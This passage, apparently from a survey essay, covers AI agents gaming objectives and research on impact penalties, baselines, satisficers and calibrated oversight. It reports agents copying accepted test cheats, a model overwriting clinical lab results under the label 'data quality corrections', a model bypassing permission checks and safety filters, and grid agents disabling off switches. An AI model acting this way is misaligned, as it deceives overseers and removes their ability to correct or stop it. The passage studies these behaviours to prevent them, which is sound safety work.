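Seeing other agents cheat had a larger effect. Once a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated as well. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw such a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one comparison, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

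Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and the studies used different problems and instructions, so their rates don't form a trend.

### Deleted and falsified records

Evidence from everyday use is more anecdotal. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer whose assistant faced failing tests and "just casually deleted my test file". In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest model, still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions", though the phrase covers more than clearing errors.

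*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated workplace scenarios in which an agent has a performance target and rules that get in its way. Some agents deleted audit flags, the marks that show an auditor where to look, and others invented data. In one scenario, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients a day and the database contains only 30. MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the 25 patients who didn't qualify and reported that it had applied "data quality corrections".

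A panel of AI judges found intentional violations in 62.8 per cent of runs by Grok 4.20, 21.2 per cent by GPT-5.5 and none by Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the 12 models had a rate of at least 25 per cent. The scenarios deliberately include loopholes, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents falsify records in real offices.

### Whether it matters that the count runs downwards

Systems can also find shortcuts when the objective is to increase a quantity rather than drive it to zero. The goal in the clinical trial was more patients. In the boat race, the agent earns reward for following arrows round a track, and GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off a single arrow, collecting points without advancing along the track.

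No published experiment appears to give language models the same task both as something to minimise and as something to maximise. The closest is one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, in which a purchasing agent's stated goal is cost reduction. But the agent's actual target is to get an order through a budget audit, which is a threshold, and the scenario includes no comparison with a goal of raising revenue. An experiment that made the comparison would also need carefully matched wording, because in two scenarios with almost identical statistical checks, the models misbehaved 66.7 per cent of the time when preparing a journal submission and 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal.

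Even without that experiment, we can work out which shortcuts each kind of score rewards. Suppose a program passes eight tests and fails two.

| Score | At the start | Delete one failing test | Delete every test | Add a test that always passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests, to be minimised | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Passing tests, to be maximised | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Share of tests that pass, to be maximised | 80% | 89% | Undefined | 82% |

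Deleting every test gives the best possible result on the first score and the worst possible on the second. An agent that maximises the number of passing tests has no reason to delete them, but it has a reason to add thousands of worthless ones. The third score rewards both deleting tests and adding worthless ones, although it is a maximising objective.

A floor therefore affects what kind of shortcut is available more than whether one exists. When zero is the best score, destroying things can be the easiest way to reach it, as it was for the program that returned an empty list. A maximiser's shortcuts are more likely to produce fakes, like the tests that always pass. A deletion is harder to undo than an added fake, which people can discard. But a fake can also replace something real, as when MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the patients' laboratory results.

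### Holding a quantity at a target

Designers could avoid giving an agent a reason to remove everything by asking it to keep a quantity close to some level. Q is then the distance from that level, so removing everything makes Q larger. This only helps if the agent keeps pursuing the target it was given.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models would do so. In the simplest task, a level moves up or down at random, and the model chooses how much to add at each step. The target is 100. The model earns 1 point for each unit it adds. When the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses 10 points for each unit of that distance. In a harder version, it controls two independent levels at once. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each completed ten runs of 100 steps and were shown every past action and its results.

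With one level, both models mostly succeeded. With two, they often managed well at first and then pushed one of the levels far past its target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units at a time, then 20, then 25, and was adding 325 by step 99. The second level was then almost 11,000 units too high. The model earned 325 points for that last addition and lost about 110,000 for missing the target.

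The model could have scored far better by doing nothing, so a shortcut doesn't explain this. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that it may have been continuing the pattern of its own recent answers, or falling back on a tendency to maximise. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the result may not apply to current ones. But it shows that stating a bounded objective clearly doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour, even after a model has behaved sensibly for dozens of steps.

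### Whether understanding an instruction is enough

Thorstad objects that stories about agents following a badly specified goal to absurd lengths assume that designers must write the goal as a crude formula. Language models, he argues, understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, saying that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering.

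Some of the newest results support him. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the faulty test and reported it every time. GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on the LiveCodeBench problems once the instructions were explicit enough, whereas GenProg could not have responded to instructions.

But a model can understand a rule and still break it. Li and colleagues asked models to judge records of their own runs. GPT-5.5 judged 14 of its 17 violations unethical, and Grok 4.20 judged 46 of its 49 unethical. The judging instructions included a detailed list of what counts as misconduct, so the models may have noticed afterwards what they had overlooked while working. That explanation fits Vaid's agents less well, since some of them said they copied earlier cheats because those cheats had been accepted.

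Thorstad's test was also easy, because he asked a model in conversation about an obviously monstrous plan. The coding agents had an unfinished task, a number that showed it was unfinished and a small dishonest step that would make the number look right. Understanding seems to protect much better against the first situation than the second. More capable models may not solve the problem by themselves either, since Anthropic says that reducing this kind of cheating during training gets harder as models advance.

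Even so, Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would disempower humanity. The fact that models alter tests is weak evidence for that claim, because a model that would edit a test might still refuse to harm anyone.

### How close this comes to seeking power

Most of these agents didn't need more power than they had. They edited files they could already edit, much as R. N. Smart's ruler already had the weapon. An agent that met a barrier and acquired new abilities or permissions to get past it would bear more directly on instrumental convergence.

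Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains a few small examples. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But in rare cases it worked around safety filters or broken permission controls, and in very rare cases it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs Anthropic monitored. During outside testing, the model also exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

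Anthropic notes that in the cases its monitoring caught, the model was pursuing the user's task and not an independent goal of its own. That rules out one worrying explanation, but instrumental convergence doesn't require an independent goal. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged only because it has been told to play chess. A model that switches off permission checks to finish an ordinary job is a minor example of the same thing, far from the catastrophic version that Thorstad disputes. Permission checks can obstruct almost any task, so these cases give no reason to think that minimisers are more likely than maximisers to bypass them.

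## What happens when the quantity minimised is the agent's own impact

An agent that deletes a test file to finish its job has changed something its designers wanted left alone. Researchers call such a change a side effect. Some have tried to prevent side effects in general with an impact measure, a formula for how much the agent has changed the world, which they subtract from its reward as a penalty. Impact can't fall below zero, so the penalty is floor-bounded, but its purpose is to rule out drastic action.

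*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field, gives two reasons to want a general penalty on impact. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, so designers could reuse what they learn about side effects. People have also arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. The survey suggests penalising influence as well, so that an agent stays out of positions from which it could easily do damage.

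### A limited task and an unlimited penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They wanted u to have a maximum that the AI can come close to without much difficulty. They wanted R to have no maximum.

This asymmetry limits how much impact the agent will accept in exchange for success. Suppose u is the share of contaminant that the reservoir agent removes, and μ is 1. Ordinary filtering removes 95 per cent with an impact of 0.02, for a score of 0.93. Taking over every business on the river removes 100 per cent with an impact of 50, for a score of −49. The takeover can't add more than 0.05 to u, so the agent would never accept more than 0.05 of extra impact for it. If u were the number of litres of clean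 water in the world, the takeover might add a million to u, which would far outweigh an impact of 50. A cap on R would cause a different problem, because once impact had reached the cap, further damage would not lower the agent's score.

Defining R is harder, since everything an AI does moves some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein's main idea is to choose millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. If V stands for one complete set of values for these facts, then

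R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if it is off)|

They use probabilities because the world is chaotic. In their example, an AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then votes for Alice and decides a close election. The AI changed history but could not have predicted the result, so the two probabilities hardly differ and its impact counts as low.

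A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so this version of R has a maximum, despite the general requirement that it have none. The designers would have to compensate with a larger μ, and even then the penalty would be the same for a disaster that had reached the maximum and for a worse one.

### Choosing a baseline and a measure of change

Later researchers built penalties that they could test in small simulated worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated two decisions. A baseline is the state of the world with which the designers compare the actual one, and a deviation measure converts the difference into a number. At each step the agent receives

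r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, d is the deviation and β is the weight. An agent with this reward can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large. It will walk round a vase, because knocking it over saves only a few steps.

There are three common baselines:

- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
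- Inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at its latest step, but had acted as it did before that.

The first two deviation measures use reachability. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 otherwise. (This R is unrelated to the one in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula.) A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

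Unreachability: d = 1 − R(s; s′)

Relative reachability: d = average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Attainable utility: d = average over a set of goals g of |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

Unreachability depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. In the third formula, V_g(s) is the best score the agent could get from state s if its goal were g. The measure therefore resembles the POWER formula, but it tracks changes in these scores.

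The third measure comes from attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They assume that designers will specify the task wrongly at first and want to correct it later. An agent that remains able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably remain able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down yet. In their experiments, five random goals were enough.

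Suppose the reservoir agent could release water and kill one or both of two old, irreplaceable orchards. There are four possible states: both orchards alive, only the east one alive, only the west one alive, and neither alive. In the baseline, both are alive. The two goals for attainable utility are a living east orchard and a living west orchard, each worth 1.

| Orchards killed | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
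|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Under the unreachability measure, an agent that has killed one orchard can kill the other without further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a puzzle in which a box blocks the agent's way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes the box aside, and the agent can push it back later, but doing so leaves the agent on the other side of the box. Neither route allows an exact return to the start, so both incur the full penalty, and agents with this measure took the short route whatever the baseline. Agents with either of the other two measures took the longer route.

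Relative reachability still has a milder form of the weakness. With ten orchards there are 1,024 states, and each orchard the agent kills halves the number it can reach. Killing the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, but killing the tenth adds only about 0.001. With attainable utility and one goal for each orchard, each killing adds 0.1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could correct this, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

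### Keeping the world as it was

A starting-state baseline penalises the agent for every change since it began, including changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Agents that combined this baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because an eaten dish can't be restored. Agents that combined it with unreachability left the dish alone, but only because they couldn't return to the starting state whatever they did, so their penalty was always at its maximum.

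Both inaction baselines cured the problem. The customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so letting it happen costs nothing.

A starting-state penalty would give a very capable agent a reason to stop people from eating, ageing, building and moving house. The reservoir agent would also have to stop the rain. Holding the world still would take enormous power, so minimising impact this way could require a takeover.

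The inaction baseline doesn't remove this danger entirely. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI might gain control of the world and set their chosen facts to any values. Suppose the reservoir agent's ordinary work has already put it on course for an impact of 10, because people have noticed the clean water and begun to settle nearby. If the agent could bring the measured impact down to 2 by controlling the whole valley, it would incur a smaller penalty by doing so. A takeover could lower the measured impact only if the measure left out most of what the takeover changed, and Armstrong and Levinstein use a large number of facts to make that unlikely. They hope the penalty will stop an AI before it starts to make sweeping changes.

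A stepwise baseline avoids the incentive because it includes the results of the agent's earlier actions. The settlers are now part of that baseline, so interfering with them would count as impact.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) replaces the penalty with an extra reward for staying able to do possible future tasks. Its method doesn't reward interfering with other people's actions, but the paper leaves worlds with random events to later work.

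### Undoing the task

Another fault of the inaction baseline is that it can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In a second puzzle from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised for it at every later step. Several versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the points and then put it back on the belt to break, a behaviour called offsetting.

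The reservoir agent might do the same by cleaning the water, collecting its reward and then letting the contaminant back in. Suppose it gets a reward of 50 for a clean test result, then loses 1 for each day the reservoir is cleaner than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. If it expects to run for another 17 days, letting the contaminant back in avoids up to 17 in penalties.

Whether an agent offset also depended on the deviation measure. If the measure counted only losses and ignored how long undoing a change would take, taking the vase off the belt incurred no penalty, since the agent could always put it back, so there was nothing to offset. Measures that counted every change, including gains, always produced offsetting. With a stepwise baseline, none of the agents put the vase back, because they were penalised for the rescue only once, when they made it.

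A stepwise baseline needs an extra calculation to catch delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline contains a broken vase as well. The extra calculation simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing after the drop, and compares that with what would have happened if it had never let go. The agent is then penalised as soon as it drops the vase.

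Minimising impact can still lead to harm. Victoria Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) gives an example in the forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent does something, and a red light and a pedestrian are ahead. When the agent accelerates, it is penalised for the predicted collision. From then on, the collision is the default outcome, so going through the light adds no further penalty, and braking would probably count as a new impact. An agent with the ordinary inaction baseline does have a reason to stop, because its impact is measured against what would have happened if it had never set off, in which case the pedestrian would be unharmed.

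The inaction baseline encourages the agent to repair damage but also to undo its successes, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Vika prefers to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent at every step for which the task stays done. If a rescued vase incurs an impact penalty of 0.3 per step and earns a reward of 1 per step, undoing the rescue would lose the agent a net 0.7 per step.

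Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that rewarding the agent at every step gives it a reason to resist shutdown. It would lose 0.7 for every step it was switched off, whereas an agent that had already received a single reward for a finished job would lose nothing. They also point out that some tasks have no finished state, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might be large enough for the agent to ignore other side effects. They regard offsetting as unsolved. Their first objection matters most here because rewarding every step restores the incentive that an impact penalty was supposed to remove.

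### Penalising gains as well as losses

Relative reachability counts only what the agent can no longer do. Attainable utility also counts what it has become able to do, even if it has only become better at the right task. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables its off switch ends up able to do much more than in the baseline. A measure that ignores gains would not penalise this.

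Turner and colleagues tested the design on five grid puzzles. Depending on the puzzle, the agent could trap a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or interfere with a pallet moving towards a person. In the off-switch puzzle, it couldn't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome was to fail at the task and let itself be shut down.

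| Agent | Puzzles it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Full method: attainable utility, stepwise baseline, simulated futures | None |
| The same without simulated futures | Off switch |
| The same with a starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| The same with an inaction baseline | Vase |
| The same counting only losses | Off switch |
| Relative reachability with an inaction baseline | Off switch, vase |

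The third row shows how much the result depends on how far ahead the method looks. Suppose one of the goals is worth 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. A shut-down agent scores 0, so disabling the switch raises the attainable score from 0 to 250. But if the method looks only one step ahead, it assumes that an agent that waits now could still disable the switch at the next step. The gain then appears to be 1 instead of 250, and the agent disables the switch.

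Krakovna and colleagues also found that agents with an inaction baseline disabled an off switch if the measure counted only losses, but left the switch alone if the measure also counted gains. With a starting-state baseline, their agents left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agents did so only at a very high penalty weight. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best weight separately for each puzzle, which may explain the difference.

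Another natural baseline is the world as it is now. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner wrote that he liked this idea but that it gives agents strong reasons to avoid shutdown. An agent that is running and could stay running would count being switched off as a huge loss of ability. A penalty on change can therefore encourage or discourage self-preservation, depending on which baseline the designers choose.

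Penalising gains is the part of the method most relevant to power-seeking, since acquiring money, machines or authority would change how well an agent could do at most goals. The results in the grids are encouraging, but in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents the method as a way to reduce impact and says he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

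The penalty can also miss distant damage. In comments under Vika's post, Turner gives the example of a vase on the other side of the planet. Breaking it would hardly change what the agent could achieve, so the penalty would hardly increase. He thinks stopping catastrophic power-seeking is more urgent, and that a penalty could do this without information about what people value. He accepts that penalising running over ten cats more than running over two pigeons would require some information about cats and pigeons.

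### Changes that people would welcome

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that can make its product by several reactions, some of which release oxygen and others toxic waste. The agent is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If the toxic reaction produces less waste by mass, the agent will choose it. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, since the agent shuts the plant if the penalty is heavy and keeps using the toxic reaction if it is light. The penalty would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

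An impact measure needs some account of what people value to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and impact measures were meant to make it easier to supply that account. Attainable utility lets designers include one through their choice of goals, but they might choose badly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a no-agent baseline differently. They say an agent has done harm if the future is worse, by human standards, than it would have been had nobody deployed the agent. To measure how much harm, they add a second reference point, the value of a simple sequence of events that has nothing to do with what people want. The further an agent pushes the value of the future from the no-agent baseline towards this second value, the more catastrophic its performance.

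If the first value is 100 and the second is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might lower the value of the future to 99.99, and one that undid most of what people have built might lower it to 10. Removing carbon dioxide would raise the value, so it wouldn't count against the agent. But the definition is meant for researchers who want to prove things about misaligned AI. Before an agent could minimise the shortfall, its designers would have to write down the human preferences that the definition assumes.

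### Doing nothing at all

An agent compared with an inaction baseline can always bring its impact to zero by never acting. Designers avoid this by setting μ, the weight on the impact penalty, low enough to make useful work worthwhile. Armstrong and Levinstein explain why that could be dangerous. If μ starts so large that the AI does nothing, and is then lowered until the AI does something, the first thing it does might be catastrophic.

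Suppose the agent has three plans. In the first case below, it can do modest work almost unnoticed. In the second, people report and discuss anything it does, and governments and companies change what they do about AI in response, so even modest work has a large impact.

| Plan | Task score u | Impact R, first case | Impact R, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest work | 0.9 | 1 | 95 |
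| Drastic action | 1 | 100 | 100 |

In the first case, modest work is the best plan for any μ between about 0.001 and 0.9, a range that is easy to hit. In the second, modest work is never the best plan. The agent does nothing when μ is above 0.01 and takes drastic action when μ is below that.

Cleverer agents could make this worse. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic world, small actions have large effects, so an agent that can predict those effects in detail will find that almost everything it does has a high impact. Designers wouldn't want to solve this by making the agent worse at prediction, because it has to foresee its side effects to avoid them. Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities might help, since most of these effects would cancel out on average, but Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had turned that idea into a working method.

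Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by a scale, the total that the agent could score on all the random goals by doing nothing. This makes it easy to predict when the agent won't finish its task. In their grids, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can't score on any of the random goals. The penalty before division then equals the scale, so the net reward is 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. The net reward for finishing is 0.33 when λ is 0.67 and negative when λ is above 1, and at those higher weights the agents never finished.

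Doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent that stops acting while driving on a motorway will probably crash. Inaction is also a poor baseline for measuring impact. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a winding road wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed anyway if the agent had done nothing. Following the road would be a better default, but then somebody has to define a sensible default for every task.

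Language models have shown both over-caution and useful caution when penalised for harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies AI agents that do favours for one another and so bypass the procedures people have set up. When agents were penalised for harm and given repeated feedback about it, some stopped making changes, in one case when the favour had been safe. Others kept helping but did it more carefully, for example by granting narrower permissions. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common either response is. In a separate test, agents always had a reviewer available and used this legitimate way to get things done. Favours fell from 54 per cent to zero, and the agents that would have asked for them completed 93 per cent of their tasks instead of 54.

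Armstrong and Levinstein suggest some ways to get useful work from an AI that would otherwise do nothing. Designers could exempt one thing from the penalty, such as a message the AI sends to its operators. The penalty would then block other routes to influence, but the message itself could be dangerous.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" suggests using two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid that is heading for Earth. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other. Each is designed to consider only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss for lack of a second coordinate, so supplying its own has almost no impact. Both AIs therefore supply their coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can detect that the other is running. It also illustrates a more general risk, that many AIs with a low impact individually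 could have a large one together.

Another difficulty is that the AI calculates its own penalty from its own probability estimates. If it changed how it makes those estimates, it could change the penalty without changing its impact. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions had the same commitment, but they don't find it fully reassuring.

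### From small grids to SafeLife

The first puzzles had dozens of states and usually one thing to damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test, and described side effects as a large and unsolved problem. The test is based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid, creating or removing cells for points. The grid also contains green patterns unrelated to the agent's task, some so fragile that the agent can destroy them by walking past.

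Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, whose worlds have billions of states, too many for the earlier method. The researchers let the agent wander at random, trained a small network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, and used that number as the only extra goal. The number had no intended meaning, and nobody told the agent that green patterns mattered.

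They compared it with an agent trained by a standard method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the standard agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, simple version | 28 per cent | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75 per cent | About the same |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63 per cent | Lower |
| Build grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39 per cent | 11 per cent higher |

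The rises in reward are surprising, since a penalty can't improve the best possible play. Turner and colleagues suspect the penalty gave the agent useful information while it was learning. At higher penalty weights, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On the three tasks where little changed by itself, it protected the green patterns about as well as attainable utility or better, though the agent usually earned less reward. On the task with new yellow cells, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. One would expect this from a penalty measured against the starting state in a world that keeps changing.

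The tests had limits. Turner and colleagues scored the agents mainly on their training worlds, and side effects tended to increase as the number of those worlds grew. An agent could also do serious damage while it was still learning. SafeLife measures broken patterns, so it provides little evidence on whether the penalty would stop a capable agent from acquiring power.

### Adjusting the penalty as the agent works

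All these methods leave the designers to choose a weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace that choice with a rule that raises or lowers the weight as results come in. They also replace the random goals with a panel of overseers, which can be weaker AI models or any other source of scores.

At each step the main agent proposes several actions and says how useful it thinks each one is. One of the options is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Each overseer scores every option, and the penalty for an action a is

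Δ(a) = sum over overseers of |score of a − score of the default|

The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λΔ. It then observes a loss, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case, and changes the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a clean step lowers it by 0.015, so λ ends where it started after twenty steps with one violation.

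Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps the average loss is at most

α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1]/n

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ* is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. If λ₀ is 0, λ* is 1.5 and η is 0.3, the second term is 6/n, or 2 percentage points after 300 steps. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It does require that the default never causes a loss, that the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it, and that someone observes the losses. Noisy or delayed reports weaken the bound without destroying it.

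In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. When writing the most thorough patch, it had a 50 per cent chance of receiving a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. The quickest patch was the default and never had one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the patches, each seeing only four random files from the project.

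| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0 per cent | 12.0 per cent |
| Calibrated, target 1 per cent | 1.3 per cent | 13.0 per cent |
| Calibrated, target 5 per cent | 5.0 per cent | 14.3 per cent |
| Calibrated, target 10 per cent | 9.7 per cent | 15.3 per cent |
| Calibrated, target 25 per cent | 21.0 per cent | 19.7 per cent |
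| Always the most thorough | 55.0 per cent | 29.0 per cent |

The method kept close to its targets but lost most of the usefulness of the thorough patches. At the 5 per cent target, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than always taking the quickest patch. This may be partly because the penalty counts differences in both directions. If the overseers think a careful patch is safer than the hasty default, its penalty goes up, just as attainable utility penalises an agent for becoming more capable.

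The second experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which researchers have labelled unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of Haiku 4.5 judged its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, a target of 15 per cent cut violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward. In another, a target of 10 per cent cut them from 30 to 8.2 per cent, and the player kept 76 per cent of its reward.

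Overman and Bayati also compared their method with attainable utility preservation at a fixed weight. An agent crosses a grid where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. It does harm by stepping on occupied squares. In one pair of summer runs, the fixed-weight agent did 88 units of harm and the calibrated one did 61. In winter the fixed-weight agent did only 19, but it once stood still for 33 steps out of 70. The calibrated agent explored nearly twice as many squares and did 55 units of harm.

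Overman and Bayati call the winter result the correct trade-off because the agent explored more when the stakes were lower, with fewer animals on each square. The result also shows how far the method is from driving impact to zero. Each step without a violation lowers the weight, so an agent that behaves well gets more freedom, and if it has a harmful use for that freedom, it will eventually cause another violation. This keeps the agent from freezing, but it means treating some violations as acceptable.

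How serious that drawback is depends on what counts as a violation. Overman and Bayati accept that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An agent that poisoned the reservoir one day in a thousand would be well within a 5 per cent target.

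## Which limits on an objective weaken the pull towards drastic action

An impact penalty discourages side effects without changing the agent's task. Designers can also change the task itself, for example by telling the reservoir agent that 5 grams of contaminant is good enough, or that only this week's water counts. Such limits can do things that a floor under Q can't, but none fully rules out drastic action.

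### A level that is good enough

Suppose the designers ask for an expected Q of 5 grams or less. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that the water is clean, and thinks it would otherwise hold 100 grams, its expected Q is 5 grams, so it can stop. It has no reason to keep checking or to buy another laboratory.

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* accepts this advantage but argues that the agent could easily lose it. An agent that always picks the best option does at least as well on average as one that sometimes settles for less. So if the reservoir agent has a plan that meets its target, it could also meet the target by rewriting itself as a minimiser and letting the minimiser carry out the plan. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting itself may be easier. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers,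 unless their designers ban every version of this self-rewriting.

Several readers objected that an agent already on course to meet its target has no reason to change. The reply was that rewriting itself would also pass the test, so the agent has no reason to avoid it either. Another reader described a game show in which an agent fails if it stays a satisficer. In a reservoir version, a storm is as likely as not, and if it comes it will leave 6 grams whatever the agent does. If the weather stays dry, someone will offer the agent a filter that leaves 5 grams and, if it declines, a better one that leaves 4. A satisficer takes the first filter because it passes, so its expected result before the weather is known is 5.5 grams, which misses its target. A minimiser would wait for the better filter and expect exactly 5, so the satisficer can meet its target by becoming a minimiser.

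An agent that chose a whole plan in advance could simply plan to decline the first filter, without rewriting anything. If several plans met the threshold, it could still use its old rule to choose between them. The argument therefore shows only that a threshold permits an agent to become a minimiser, which is less than the post's title suggests. As with the theorem on satisficers, the danger depends on how the agent picks among acceptable plans. It also depends on how strict the threshold is. Ordinary filtering can probably meet a target of 5 grams, but if the target were a billionth of a gram, or an end to nearly all suffering, the few plans that met it might all be drastic.

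In the reservoir case, a satisficer might also build a helper that gathers resources and keeps going after the satisficer has stopped. If the designers require the expected result never to fall below the target again, the agent could comply by cutting itself off from new information, since an agent that learns nothing new never has to revise its expectations.

The designers must also decide whether the threshold applies to the average or to each outcome. A satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips on average would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. A floor under Q prevents this kind of gamble, since no result can be good enough to make up for a near-certain failure. If Q can't fall below zero and its average is at most 5 grams, the chance of 500 grams or more can't exceed 1 per cent, a guarantee that requires both the floor and the threshold.

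### Choosing from what trusted people would do

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to settle for less than the best. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, describes an agent called a quantilizer. It starts with a probability distribution over actions that people trust, such as how likely a human operator is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of them at random, in proportion to its original probability.

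The method limits harm that the designers forgot to include in the objective. Let D(a) be the probability that the operators would take action a, and let c(a) be its hidden harm, which can't be negative. The quantilizer either drops an action or keeps it, and the actions it keeps make up a fraction q of the original probability. It therefore takes action a with a probability of at most D(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

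quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (operators' expected harm)/q

A 0.1-quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best tenth of the actions its operators might take, causes at most ten times as much harm in expectation as the operators would, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much.

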